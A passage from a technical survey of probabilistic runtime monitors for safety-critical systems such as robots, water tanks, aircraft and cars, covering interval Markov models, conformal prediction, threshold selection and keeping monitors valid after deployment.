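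Suppose the limits from N are 0.001 to 0.031 for X, 0.18 to 0.30 for N and 0.69 to 0.81 for C. The lower limits add up to 0.871, which leaves 0.129. X takes 0.030 of this and N takes the other 0.099, so the worst probabilities are 0.031, 0.279 and 0.69. The backward calculation repeats this choice at every step:

r_h(s) = max over P of Σ P(s → s′) × r_{h−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where P ranges over all the distributions that the intervals allow. With similar intervals for the steps from C, the three-step risk from N is 0.049. That is only slightly more than the 0.047 in the table, because most of the increase comes from the two collision probabilities.

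This calculation can use different probabilities at each step, whereas a fixed system has the same ones throughout. This can only raise the result, so the estimate remains conservative. The calculation also sets the probabilities for each state separately. If worn brakes raise the collision risk in one state and the chance of skidding in another, the true values change together, but the worst case may combine values that could never occur at the same time. Accounting for such links exactly takes a lot of computation, and the general problem is NP-hard according to the survey.

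### Intervals that update with new data

The worst case is only as trustworthy as the limits. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, update them with each new batch of runs. If the batch contains m steps from a state, and k of them follow a given transition, the new limits are

lower′ = (n × lower + k) / (n + m) and upper′ = (n × upper + k) / (n + m).

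The strength n is the number of steps the old interval counts for, and it grows by m after each update. In their experiments, every uncertain transition starts with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and a strength of 10. For the robot's step from N to X, the 200 recorded steps and two collisions narrow the interval to between 0.0095 and 0.057. For the unseen step from C to X, the upper limit falls to 0.0099.

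The method uses a smaller strength when new data contradict the old interval. Suppose the limits for N to X are 0.005 and 0.015, with a normal strength of 100 and a reduced strength of 10. If five of the next 100 steps end in a collision, the observed frequency of 0.05 is above the upper limit, so the method uses the reduced strength to compute the new upper limit, which rises to 0.047 instead of 0.033. The lower limit rises to 0.028 if the data do not contradict any of the lower limits, so the interval becomes wider than before. Engineers can also cap the strength to limit how much old data outweigh new data, which helps the model adapt if the system changes.

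If the true probabilities stay fixed, the intervals converge to them as the number of steps grows, but an interval may not contain the true probability at any particular moment. The interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, while the typical sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so with more data the interval misses the true value more often, though by less. After the robot's 200 steps, the interval for staying in N runs from 0.229 to 0.276. The standard error of that frequency is 0.03, so an interval built this way would miss the true value almost half the time.

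The method is nevertheless very cautious about rare dangers when the sample is small. The upper limit is the frequency the engineers would get if they added ten imaginary steps to the data, all going to the same state. With these intervals, the robot's three-step risk from N is 0.085, six times the fitted value. If the engineers had 20,000 steps from N with the same frequencies, the ten imaginary steps would hardly matter. The upper limit for N to X would be 0.0105, and the true probability would exceed such a limit about one time in four.

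The protection is also weak when overestimating a probability makes the monitor underestimate the risk. In the earlier fault-code example, the code appeared once in 200 healthy moments, although its true frequency was 0.1%. The update rule gives a lower limit of 0.48%, just under the observed 0.5%. When the code appears, a monitor that uses the worst case within the resulting interval calculates the probability of a fault as 0.16, while the correct figure is 0.47.

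### From an interval model to a monitor

Skurka and colleagues use this update rule to learn interval HMMs. They record simulated runs in which the state is visible and take the possible transitions as known. They also convert uncertainty about the sensors into uncertainty about transitions, so that one rule covers both. For each trace, the monitor reports

M(τ) = max over H of R_H(τ),

where H ranges over all the HMMs that fit the intervals and R_H(τ) is the risk that H gives for the trace. The maximum therefore covers the belief about the present state as well as what may happen next.

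The researchers compute it by adapting Junges, Torfah and Seshia's method of unrolling a model along the trace. They add the highest possible risk of each final state and treat the choice of probabilities within the intervals as a decision at each step. An existing technique turns the resulting conditional probability into an ordinary one that a model checker can maximise. The computing time still grows only polynomially with the length of the trace.

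A one-line proof shows that if the true HMM lies within the intervals, the monitor never underestimates the risk on any trace, because it takes the maximum over a set of models that includes the true one. A second proof shows that the learned monitor converges to the ideal monitor as the number of samples grows without limit. Neither proof establishes that the true HMM lies within the learned intervals after a finite number of runs, so the evidence that the monitor is cautious when engineers stop collecting data is experimental.

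The researchers also choose where to collect more data. For a set of test traces, they compute the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow. Until the average gap between the two falls below a chosen limit, they take the traces with wide gaps, estimate which states the system may have been in along the way, and start new simulations from those states. This requires a simulator that can start in any state, so it cannot be done with recordings from a fleet of cars. A narrow gap shows that the intervals are narrow, but it is no evidence that they contain the true model.

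### Results on the benchmarks

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on games, robots and aircraft. For benchmarks marked "also coarse", they repeated the test but hid some of the system's variables from the learner.

| Benchmark | States | Transitions | Trace length | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders (also coarse) | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| One robot tracking another, small | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
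| One robot tracking another, larger (also coarse) | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Aircraft landing, small (also coarse) | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Aircraft landing, large | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Aircraft landing, largest (also coarse) | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

They learned each monitor ten times and usually tested it on 500 traces. On the small robot benchmark, as described earlier, ordinary HMMs understated the risk far more often than interval HMMs. The interval monitor understated the risk to a significant degree only on coarse snakes and ladders, and it did so on fewer traces than the ordinary HMM. The 1/m intervals failed less often than one might expect. One likely reason is that the monitor takes the worst-case end of many intervals at once, so an interval that is too narrow matters less when others are too wide.

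The same caution could have caused many false alarms. The researchers compared the monitors' error rates with those of the ideal monitor, which also makes mistakes. Except in coarse snakes and ladders, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. Its false-alarm rate was only slightly higher. When the learner had all the variables, the interval monitor's error rates could be almost identical to the ideal monitor's.

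Two methods that don't use a model of the system did worse. One was a linear regression from observations to risk. Its error rates changed too smoothly with the threshold to match those of the ideal monitor, and on coarse snakes and ladders it missed far more dangers than the interval monitor. The other was a neural network combined with conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-back data to bound a predictor's errors. It was very inaccurate, which the researchers attribute to its being designed for systems without randomness. The interval models had an advantage in this comparison because their learner received the list of states and possible transitions, while the other two methods worked from observations alone. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of that knowledge than for any general weakness of learning without a model.

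Directed sampling helped on some benchmarks. On the coarse version of the larger robot benchmark, it produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference on the small landing benchmark. The next table gives typical times for the larger robot benchmark.

| Method | Learning time | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval HMM, directed sampling | 110 s | 20 ms |
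| Interval HMM, ordinary sampling | 220 s | 20 ms |
| Ordinary HMM | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Linear regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction (on a graphics processor) | 345 s | 1.6 ms |

An estimate every 20 milliseconds is fast enough for a monitor that runs ten times a second. But these traces had only 12 observations, and the computation time grows with the length of the trace.

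On the largest models, the method did not produce a usable monitor. It did not finish within 12 hours on the full version of the largest landing benchmark. On the coarse version of that benchmark and on the second-largest benchmark, every method gave estimates far from those of the ideal monitor. The interval monitor still avoided understating the risk, but its estimates were far too high. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped sampling too early and that violations were much rarer in these models.

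### Intervals with a stated confidence

The proof still needs a guarantee that the intervals contain the true model. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) note in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* that linearly updated intervals have worked well in tests but give no such guarantee. They therefore use confidence intervals and divide the permitted error rate among the transitions. If there are u uncertain transitions and γ is the acceptable probability that at least one interval excludes its true value, each interval may do so with probability at most γ/u. All the intervals then contain their true values with probability at least 1 − γ.

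This result fits the proof by Skurka and colleagues. If engineers built an interval HMM this way, with limits for the initial states and sensor readings too, the monitor would be conservative on every trace at once with probability at least 1 − γ, which would give operators the trace-by-trace guarantee they need, within the model's assumptions.

For the robot's six transitions and γ = 0.05, the formula that Schnitzer and colleagues use gives upper limits of 0.055 for N to X and 0.0079 for C to X. With these limits, the three-step risk from N is 0.09, nearly seven times the fitted value. The linearly updated intervals gave a similar figure, but the two methods diverge as data accumulate. With 20,000 steps from N and the same frequencies, the upper limit for N to X is 0.012, compared with 0.0105 under the update rule. In the fault code example, an exact 95% interval for the code's frequency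 in healthy operation has a lower limit of 0.013%, so the worst-case probability of a fault is 0.88, which is safe but almost twice the correct figure.

Dividing the error rate among 8,667 transitions, as in the larger robot benchmark, makes the intervals for common transitions only about 2.3 times as wide as separate 95% intervals. Hoeffding's inequality would raise the upper limit for the robot's step from N to X from 0.055 to 0.127. The formula that gives 0.055 relies on a normal approximation, so its stated confidence is not exact for very rare events. Suilen and colleagues offer Hoeffding intervals as an alternative to their update rule, but their printed formula divides the width of the interval by the number of transitions, so the intervals narrow as the model grows when they should widen. Engineers need to divide the error rate instead.

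All these intervals describe one fixed set of probabilities, but the probabilities may change from day to day with conditions such as wind or wet floors. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each set of conditions as a separate environment and learn an interval model for each. In most of their tests, they took a control policy's worst result over 300 sampled environments as its guarantee. They could then state with 99% confidence that the policy would do worse than this in at most 2.7% of new environments. The actual share in those tests was between 0.2% and 0.5%. The 99% confidence statement applies only to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the 300.

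### Known dynamics and fitted perception

Cleaveland and colleagues start from equations for the system's motion and its controller. They divide the range of states into equal cells, and the model can move from one cell to another if any point in the first could reach the second under the control action. If several cells are reachable, the model does not specify which one comes next. This part of the model needs no recordings because it includes every movement the equations allow.

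Perception has no such equations. The researchers simulate the system, record the differences between the true and the estimated state, and use the frequencies of these errors as probabilities. They combine the two parts and let a model checker compute, for each cell s and control action u, the lowest probability g(s, u) of staying safe within the horizon. At run time, the monitor weights these stored values by the belief b:

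reported probability of safety = Σ b(s) × g(s, u), summed over all cells s.

Besides the two conditions described earlier, a conservative model and a calibrated state estimator, their theorem assumes that once the true state is known, the monitor's output carries no further information about safety. The proof splits the probability of safety by the true state:

P(safe | reported p) = Σ P(safe | s) × P(s | reported p), summed over all states s.

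It then replaces P(s | reported p) with b(s) and P(safe | s) with the smaller value g(s, u), which gives p.

The first replacement requires a stronger condition than the paper's definition of calibration. The paper calls an estimator calibrated if, among all moments when it gives some state a probability of 0.4, the system is in that state 40% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This condition applies to each state separately, but the proof requires the probabilities of all the states to be right among the moments when the monitor gives a particular output. An estimator can meet the first condition but not the second, as in the following example, where states A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the three beliefs occur equally often.

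| Belief in A, B, C | True frequencies of A, B, C | Reported risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Every entry meets the definition of calibration. In the first two rows, for example, the belief in A is 0.2, and the system is in A in 40% of cases in the first row and 0% in the second, or 20% on average. Yet whenever the monitor reports a risk of 0.60, the true risk is 0.80. The theorem holds if the estimator is calibrated for the belief as a whole, meaning that among all moments with the same belief, each state occurs as often as the belief indicates. An exact Bayesian filter with a correct model has this property, but an estimator that engineers have checked only one state at a time may lack it.

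### The water tank study

The test system has two water tanks that each hold 100 units and lose 4.3 per step. A controller can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. The sensors are noisy and sometimes report a tank as completely empty or full. The monitor estimates the probability that the tanks will neither run dry nor overflow in the next ten steps.

With cells one unit wide, the model has 101 levels per tank and five control settings, which gives 51,005 starting states. Checking them all took about 24 hours with 50 copies of the model checker running in parallel. The perception part of the model was built from 100 simulated trials of 50 steps each.

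Cleaveland and colleagues then ran 500 test trials of 50 steps, 74 of which ended in failure. They compared a monitor that used the full belief with one that used only the belief's average and one that had the true state. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the reported and observed probability of safety, calculated after sorting the reports into ten bins. The overconfidence score, which the researchers introduced, counts only the bins where the monitor overestimated safety. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the report and the outcome. The last column gives the probability that a safe moment receives a higher safety estimate than an unsafe one.

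| Monitor | Calibration error | Overconfidence | Brier score | Safe ranked above unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the belief | 0.0157 | 0.00818 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Full belief | 0.00252 | 0.000899 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.00459 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

Using the full belief cut the calibration error to about a sixth and made the ranking of moments almost as accurate as it was with the true state. None of the three monitors was strictly conservative in the sample, since each had an overconfidence score above zero. For the monitor that used only the average, overconfidence accounted for about half of the calibration error.

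The errors are small partly because failures were rare. If every trial lasted 50 steps, at most 740 of 25,000 moments, or 3%, were within ten steps of a failure. A monitor that always reported 97% safety would have a Brier score of about 0.029 and almost no calibration error, yet it could not warn of a failure. The ranking score is therefore better evidence that these monitors can tell dangerous moments from safe ones.

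The researchers assume without proof that the model is conservative, and they expect this to hold only on average. As indirect evidence, they note that the monitor given the true state mostly understated safety. But the theorem requires the model to be conservative in every state, and averaging within a bin could hide a few dangerous states. They also found a calibration error of just 0.00656 for the state estimator, but they computed it over individual water levels, which tests the weaker definition.

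### Adding intervals to the perception model

Two years later, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues replaced the fitted perception probabilities with intervals in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). Their example is a car that brakes when its camera software detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose true confidence never falls below the stated level, and split the allowed error rate among the bins.

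Such an interval covers only the average within a bin. In their synthetic test, the detection probability is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. An interval of 0.47 to 0.53 around the average would exclude the probabilities at both ends of that bin. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes within each bin, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions. The change in this bin is 0.24, so the interval becomes 0.23 to 0.77. Narrower bins need less of this widening, but each contains less data, so its confidence interval is wider to begin with.

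They prove that the resulting range for the probability of safety contains the true value with the chosen confidence, assuming the fitted curve does not understate how much the detection probability changes within a bin. The guarantee still depends on a curve fitted to data, but on a weaker property than before.

The researchers ran a more realistic test with the driving simulator CARLA and the object detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. In 500 separate braking tests from 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the crash probability. The full method's ranges contained this interval for every bin width. Without the widening step, the ranges contained it only for small bins. The ranges from plain frequencies never contained the true value. In the synthetic test, the full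 method's range was very wide for large bins, and the researchers leave reducing the excess width to future work.

The confidence intervals treat the images as independent, although each approach supplied about 360 of them. The model also treats detections as independent at a given distance. If a detector misses 10% of images independently, the probability that it misses ten in a row is one in ten billion. If it instead misses one obstacle in ten in every image, perhaps because of the obstacle's colour, the probability is 0.1. Both detectors have the same detection rate in every bin, so wider intervals around that rate do not solve the problem. Engineers would have to add the type of obstacle to the model's state.

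### Choosing between the two

An interval HMM learns the system's dynamics from recordings, so those recordings must include every state that matters. When the dynamics are already known, engineers need data only on perception errors, which they can pool across many situations. The water tank model covers 51,005 starting states with 5,000 recorded steps. Pooling assumes that the errors follow the same pattern everywhere. If a sensor is less reliable when a tank is almost full, the pooled frequencies will understate the error at those levels, where it matters most.

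The two approaches also need different prior knowledge. For an interval HMM, engineers have to know the states and which transitions are possible. If they wrongly rule out a transition, its probability stays at zero, however wide the other intervals are. The second approach needs equations for the motion and the controller, which engineers usually have for a car or a tank but not for a software agent or a pedestrian. If those equations are wrong, for example because the brakes are weaker than specified, the guarantee no longer holds, just as it doesn't when an interval HMM is missing a transition.

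The remedy for a false alarm depends on its cause. An interval model overstates the risk most where it has few data, and more runs reduce the excess. In a model built from cells, the excess comes from the cells themselves. A tank that starts with 45.5 units and receives no water for ten steps still holds 2.5. In the model, the level can fall by five whole cells per step, because the worst case always moves the water to the lowest cell it could reach. The tank then runs dry at the tenth step. More runs would not prevent this false alarm but smaller cells would, although halving their width in both tanks would roughly quadruple the number of starting states, and checking the existing ones took 24 hours.

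## Testing the monitor and keeping it valid in use

Even a monitor designed to overstate the risk can understate it if one of its assumptions is wrong. Engineers therefore need to test the finished monitor on runs they did not use to choose the states, fit the model or set the alarm threshold. During the test, the monitor should record its estimates without acting on them, because if it stopped the system at every alarm, engineers could not tell whether a violation would have followed.

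### Counting violations in fresh runs

Suppose the engineers want to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1% whenever the monitor reports at most 1%. They need 299 independent runs without a violation, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995 such runs. If one run ends in a violation, they need 473 runs in total for the 1% limit.

Steps from the same run are not independent, so the engineers have to count runs rather than steps. Six runs of 50 steps contain 300 steps, but if none of the six runs contains a violation, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 39% of runs contain one.

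A fuller test covers the whole range of reported risks. Suppose the engineers record 2,000 new robot episodes and pick one moment at random from each. They group the moments by reported risk and count how many in each group were followed by a violation within the horizon. They then use the binomial formula to compute a one-sided upper confidence limit on each group's violation probability.

| Reported risk | Average report | Moments | Violations | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
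|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 0.006 | 1,500 | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0042 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.030 | 400 | 9 | 0.0225 | 0.039 |
| Above 0.05 | 0.120 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the lowest group, the upper limit is below the average report, so the data support the claim that the monitor is conservative there on average. The middle group had fewer violations than the monitor predicted, but its upper limit is above 0.030, so the engineers need more runs to decide. In the top group, the monitor understates the risk, since the chance of 20 or more violations would be about 1.5% if its reports were right. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so engineers who want 95% confidence in all three at once can compute each at 98.3% confidence.

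A single summary score can hide an error in one group. The expected calibration error that Cleaveland and colleagues use weights each group by its size, so it is only 0.009 for this table, although the monitor understates the risk in the most dangerous group by 0.08.

A group can also hide a dangerous minority of moments. Suppose the robot was speeding at 15 of the 1,500 low-risk moments, with a true risk of 0.1 each time, and the other moments carried no risk. The engineers would expect 1.5 violations, and the group would usually pass. If they suspect that speed matters, they should make speeding a separate group before they look at the results. Supporting a 1% limit for that group takes 299 speeding runs without a violation. If only one run in 100 involves speeding, collecting them would take about 29,900 ordinary runs, so it is better to make the robot speed deliberately on a test track.

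To test the stricter, trace-by-trace condition, engineers would need many runs with the same trace, which in practice only a simulator can supply. Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, use one to check logs that are noisy or have gaps. Their program generates random trajectories, keeps those that match every record in the log, and looks for a violation. It concludes that a matching trajectory is safe with probability at least c if K of them contain no violation and the odds

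(1 − c^(K+1)) / c^(K+1)

reach a chosen value, such as 100,000 to 1. For c = 0.99, this takes 1,145 trajectories. Ghosh and André look for violations during the logged period, but engineers could simulate continuations of a trace in the same way. The result would apply to that one trace, provided the simulator is accurate.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

The test results also help engineers choose a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation. A "miss" here is a violation without an alarm, because a test reveals outcomes and not true risks. At risk r, staying silent costs r × M on average and raising an alarm costs (1 − r) × F, so the alarm is cheaper when

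r > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 0.01. This threshold assumes that an alarm always prevents the violation and that the reported risk is accurate. Engineers can avoid the second assumption by counting misses and false alarms in the test.

| Alarm when reported risk is | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.05 | 80 | 11 |
| at least 0.01 | 471 | 2 |
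| anything at all | 1,969 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 391 false alarms and prevents nine misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 43 times as bad as a false alarm. If the true rate in the middle group were at its upper limit of 0.039, a factor of 25 would be enough. A cautious operator who considers a miss 30 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore choose the lower threshold.

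These counts refer to single moments. A monitor that gives a false alarm at 1% of safe moments, independently each time, would sound at least once in 63% of safe runs with 100 steps. Operators who care about interrupted runs therefore need to count whole runs. After choosing a threshold, the engineers should confirm its error rates on a second set of fresh runs, because it may have looked best on the first set partly by luck.

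### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on held-out runs to correct its predictions. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to predictions of a safety margin, such as the smallest distance a robot will keep from any obstacle. A negative margin means a violation.

Suppose the engineers have 99 held-out runs. For each, they subtract the actual margin from the predicted one, so a positive error means the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, which might be 0.4 metres. In use, the monitor subtracts 0.4 metres from every predicted margin and gives the verdict "safe" only if the result is positive. With k held-out runs and a permitted error rate δ, the rank is (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

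The method works because the error on a new run is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the old and new errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the correction. The predictor can be any program and the system does not have to be a Markov chain, but the new run must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

The 95% is an average over both new runs and possible sets of held-out runs. With 99 held-out runs, about 44% of possible sets give a correction that covers fewer than 95% of new runs, and 2.5% give one that covers fewer than 90%. Because the guarantee also averages over new runs, the monitor can still reach 95% overall if 4% of runs take place on ice and the corrected prediction is too optimistic on all of them.

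The guarantee limits the share of all runs in which the monitor gives the verdict "safe" and a violation follows. If failures are rare, a monitor that detects nothing can meet it. The robot collided in 3.8% of its recorded episodes, so a monitor that always gave the verdict "safe" would stay within a limit of 5%. More than 5% of the "safe" verdicts can also be wrong, because the limit is a share of all runs. If the monitor gives that verdict in only one run in ten, half of those verdicts could be wrong.

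Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They trained a neural network on 1,520 runs, computed the correction from 5,680 others and tested it on 100 more, with δ = 0.05. The correction covered the error in 96 of the 100 test runs, and no "safe" verdict was wrong. Runs without a "safe" verdict also count as successes in the second result, so that result does not show how often safe flights received a "safe" verdict.

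They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, with 200 held-out runs for each. The correction covered 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. For one controller, a single run violated the requirement after a "safe" verdict.

A second version of the method bounds the error of every predicted state, which helps engineers see what may go wrong and when. It divides δ among the future steps. For the aircraft's 200 steps, each bound may fail with probability 0.00025, so this version requires at least 3,999 held-out runs. The driving study had too few runs to use this version.

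In these tests, the guarantee applies to one fixed moment in each run, such as step 230 of the flight. A monitor that reports continuously needs a stronger guarantee. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares a guarantee for one random moment per run with one that covers all moments of a run together. It bases the second on the largest error in each held-out run. The paper's monitor estimates from images whether a requirement has held over the last few steps rather than predicting whether it will hold, but the same statistics apply to prediction.

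The evaluation used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 scenarios for the correction and 567 for the test. On one requirement, with a permitted error rate of 10% and the random-moment guarantee, the monitor rated 85% of moments safe, and 98.5% of those ratings were correct. But only about 4% of all moments were unsafe, and the monitor rated 31.9% of those safe. With the whole-run guarantee, it rated none of the unsafe moments safe, but it rated only 52% of all moments safe.

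Engineers can also apply conformal methods to reported probabilities. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use camera images to predict the probability that a vehicle will be safe some steps later. They divide the predictions into groups of equal size, repeatedly draw random samples from each group, and measure the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of safe outcomes. They use a high quantile of these gaps as the group's error bound.

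With a target of 95%, the bounds covered between 96% and 99% of the errors on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole-balancing cart and a small physical car. The bounds were on average 0.09, 0.04 and 0.06 wide, respectively, which is far too wide to support a claim that the risk is below 1%. The method also draws its samples from outcomes already in the group, so if the group has no recorded violation, the samples will never include one. The binomial upper limit allows for violations not yet seen.

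Subtracting the same correction everywhere is needlessly conservative in situations that are much more predictable than others. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) instead train a model to predict a range of margins for each state and then correct the range. They tested this on four random processes in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*. The range can be wider in less predictable states, but the conformal guarantee still holds only on average across states.

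### Allowing for changed conditions

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the guarantee to a system that behaves differently in use. They assume an upper limit ε on the difference between the old and new distributions. If engineers measure the difference in total variation distance, the rank becomes

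(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

In a simulated swarm of five drones, the researchers lowered the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 and estimated ε at 0.172. With 500 held-out runs and δ = 0.2, the ordinary correction is the 401st smallest error and the larger correction is the 487th. Over 50 repetitions, the ordinary correction tended to cover fewer than the required 80% of new runs, while the larger one usually covered more.

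If ε is as large as δ, the correction becomes infinite and the monitor can never give the verdict "safe". A speed change of less than 2% was therefore enough to rule out a 95% guarantee. The researchers also estimated ε from runs under the new conditions, and engineers may not have such runs when they deploy a system.

The engineers can make a more precise correction if they know which situations have become more common. If wet floors occur in 2% of held-out runs but 10% of runs in use, the engineers can count each wet run five times and each dry run 0.92 times when they choose the quantile. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate such weights from data for safety rules learned from trajectories. Reweighting assumes that wet floors are as dangerous in use as in the held-out runs, and it cannot help if those runs include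 no wet floors.

### What changes after deployment

There is little evidence from systems in everyday service. Hoxha and colleagues used recorded driving in which no monitor was active, and they drew their images from the vehicles' recorded positions, not camera footage. Zhao and colleagues worked in a simulator. For their physical tests, Mao and colleagues used a small model car on a two-lane track. None of these studies followed a monitor through months of drift, software updates and its own interventions.

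Tests on the small physical car suggest that results from simulators may be too favourable. For one type of network, the average gap between predicted and observed safety at the longest horizon after calibration was 0.009 on the simulated racing car and 0.075 on the physical car.

Learned components can also fail abruptly on unfamiliar input. Mao and colleagues use one neural network to forecast future images and another to classify them as safe or unsafe. For a simulated racing car, the second network classified 0.42% of unsafe images as safe when the images were ordinary, but 52.78% when they were forecasts that differed strongly from its training data. The researchers reduced this to 7.07% by adjusting the network to each new image with a single training step, which pushes it towards confident and consistent answers across several altered copies of the image. For a pole-balancing cart,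 the same adjustment only reduced the error from 21.51% to 16.72%. Because the adjustment uses no labels, it can also make the network consistently wrong.

Updates to the controller or the AI model behind it are easier to notice than gradual drift, but a single update can make the whole test out of date. The 299 clean runs apply only to the version that produced them. A team that releases a new version every week and records 40 test runs a week will never collect 299 runs of one version.

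Refitting a monitor to logs that include interventions can make it underestimate risk. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), the monitor triggers a safety override when the worst margin within its error bounds is negative. The log then contains only the rescued run, not what would have happened without the override. The same is true when a human supervisor takes the controls.

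Suppose an approaching robot has a collision risk of 0.02 per step, estimated from two collisions in 100 steps, and the alarm threshold is 0.015. The monitor stops the robot every time, and no collisions follow. If the engineers add these steps to their counts, the estimate falls below the threshold after 34 of them, since 2/134 = 0.0149. The monitor then no longer stops the robot, so the risk returns to 0.02 per step.

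To prevent this, engineers should log each intervention and treat the run as ending there when they estimate the risk without intervention. They can use a simulator to estimate what would have happened next. They can also model the intervention as an action with its own transition probabilities, which would show whether stopping the robot helps.

### Detecting unfamiliar traces

A monitor can check whether a new trace resembles the runs the model was learned from by computing its probability under the model. For example, engineers could compare the new trace with 999 held-out traces of the same length and flag it if its probability is among the ten lowest of all 1,000. While conditions stay the same, this flags 1% of traces. While a flag is active, the monitor should report a high risk or hand over control, because its usual estimate may have no data to support it.

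This check detects unusual behaviour, which need not be dangerous, and it can miss danger that looks ordinary. If worn brakes doubled the robot's collision risk in N from 0.01 to 0.02, almost every trace would look the same as before. The engineers could count collisions instead and investigate if 1,000 steps from N contained 16 or more. This rule would give a false warning about 5% of the time and detect the doubling about 84% of the time, but at the doubled risk the robot would collide about 20 times during those steps. The engineers would do better to watch for warning signs that are more frequent than collisions, such as longer braking distances.

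### Refitting and the earlier guarantee

When the system changes, engineers can update the model with new data. In 2009, software engineers proposed doing this continuously for web services, because designers often have to guess a service's failure rates in advance. They used a Bayesian estimator, which combines the initial estimate with observations from the running system.

For a single probability, the update only requires counting. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the probability of success has the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). The robot's two collisions in 200 steps from N give an average collision probability of 3/202, or 0.015. If five collisions follow in the next 100 steps, the average rises to 8/302, or 0.026.

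Belzner and Gabor show why the monitor should use the whole distribution rather than just the observed frequency. In their test, an agent's moves on a grid sometimes fail, and a program must accept or reject a plan after observing only ten moves. A program that relied on the observed failure rate accepted so many bad plans that it exceeded its 5% error limit. A program that drew a new failure rate from the distribution for each simulation stayed within the limit. The test favoured the second program, because the true failure rates came from the same uniform distribution that this program assumed at the start. Belzner and Gabor acknowledge that the result may depend on this choice.

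As with interval models, old data slow the update. The latest 100 steps alone give an estimated risk of 0.05, and if the engineers count each old step as a tenth of a step, the average becomes 0.051. But if this discounting keeps the monitor's data to the equivalent of 500 steps at most, the upper limit on the risk of an event it has not recorded cannot fall below about 0.006, however rare the event is.

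Refitting also means that the earlier test result no longer applies, because it was for the old monitor. Engineers cannot reuse the old test runs if they used them in the new fit or if the system has changed since the runs were recorded. The same restrictions apply to runs held out for a conformal correction.

A monitor that understates the risk can pass a 95% test up to one time in twenty, so repeated testing raises the chance of accepting a bad version. To limit the total chance to 5% over 20 updates, the engineers could allow each test an error rate of 0.25%. Confirming a 1% limit on the risk would then take 597 runs without a violation per update, about twice as many as a single 95% test needs.

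Until a new version of the monitor has passed its tests, engineers can run it alongside the old one and act on the higher of the two risk estimates. The combined estimate is conservative on every trace where at least one monitor is. It will probably cause more false alarms, and it gives no protection where both models lack the same dangerous transition.
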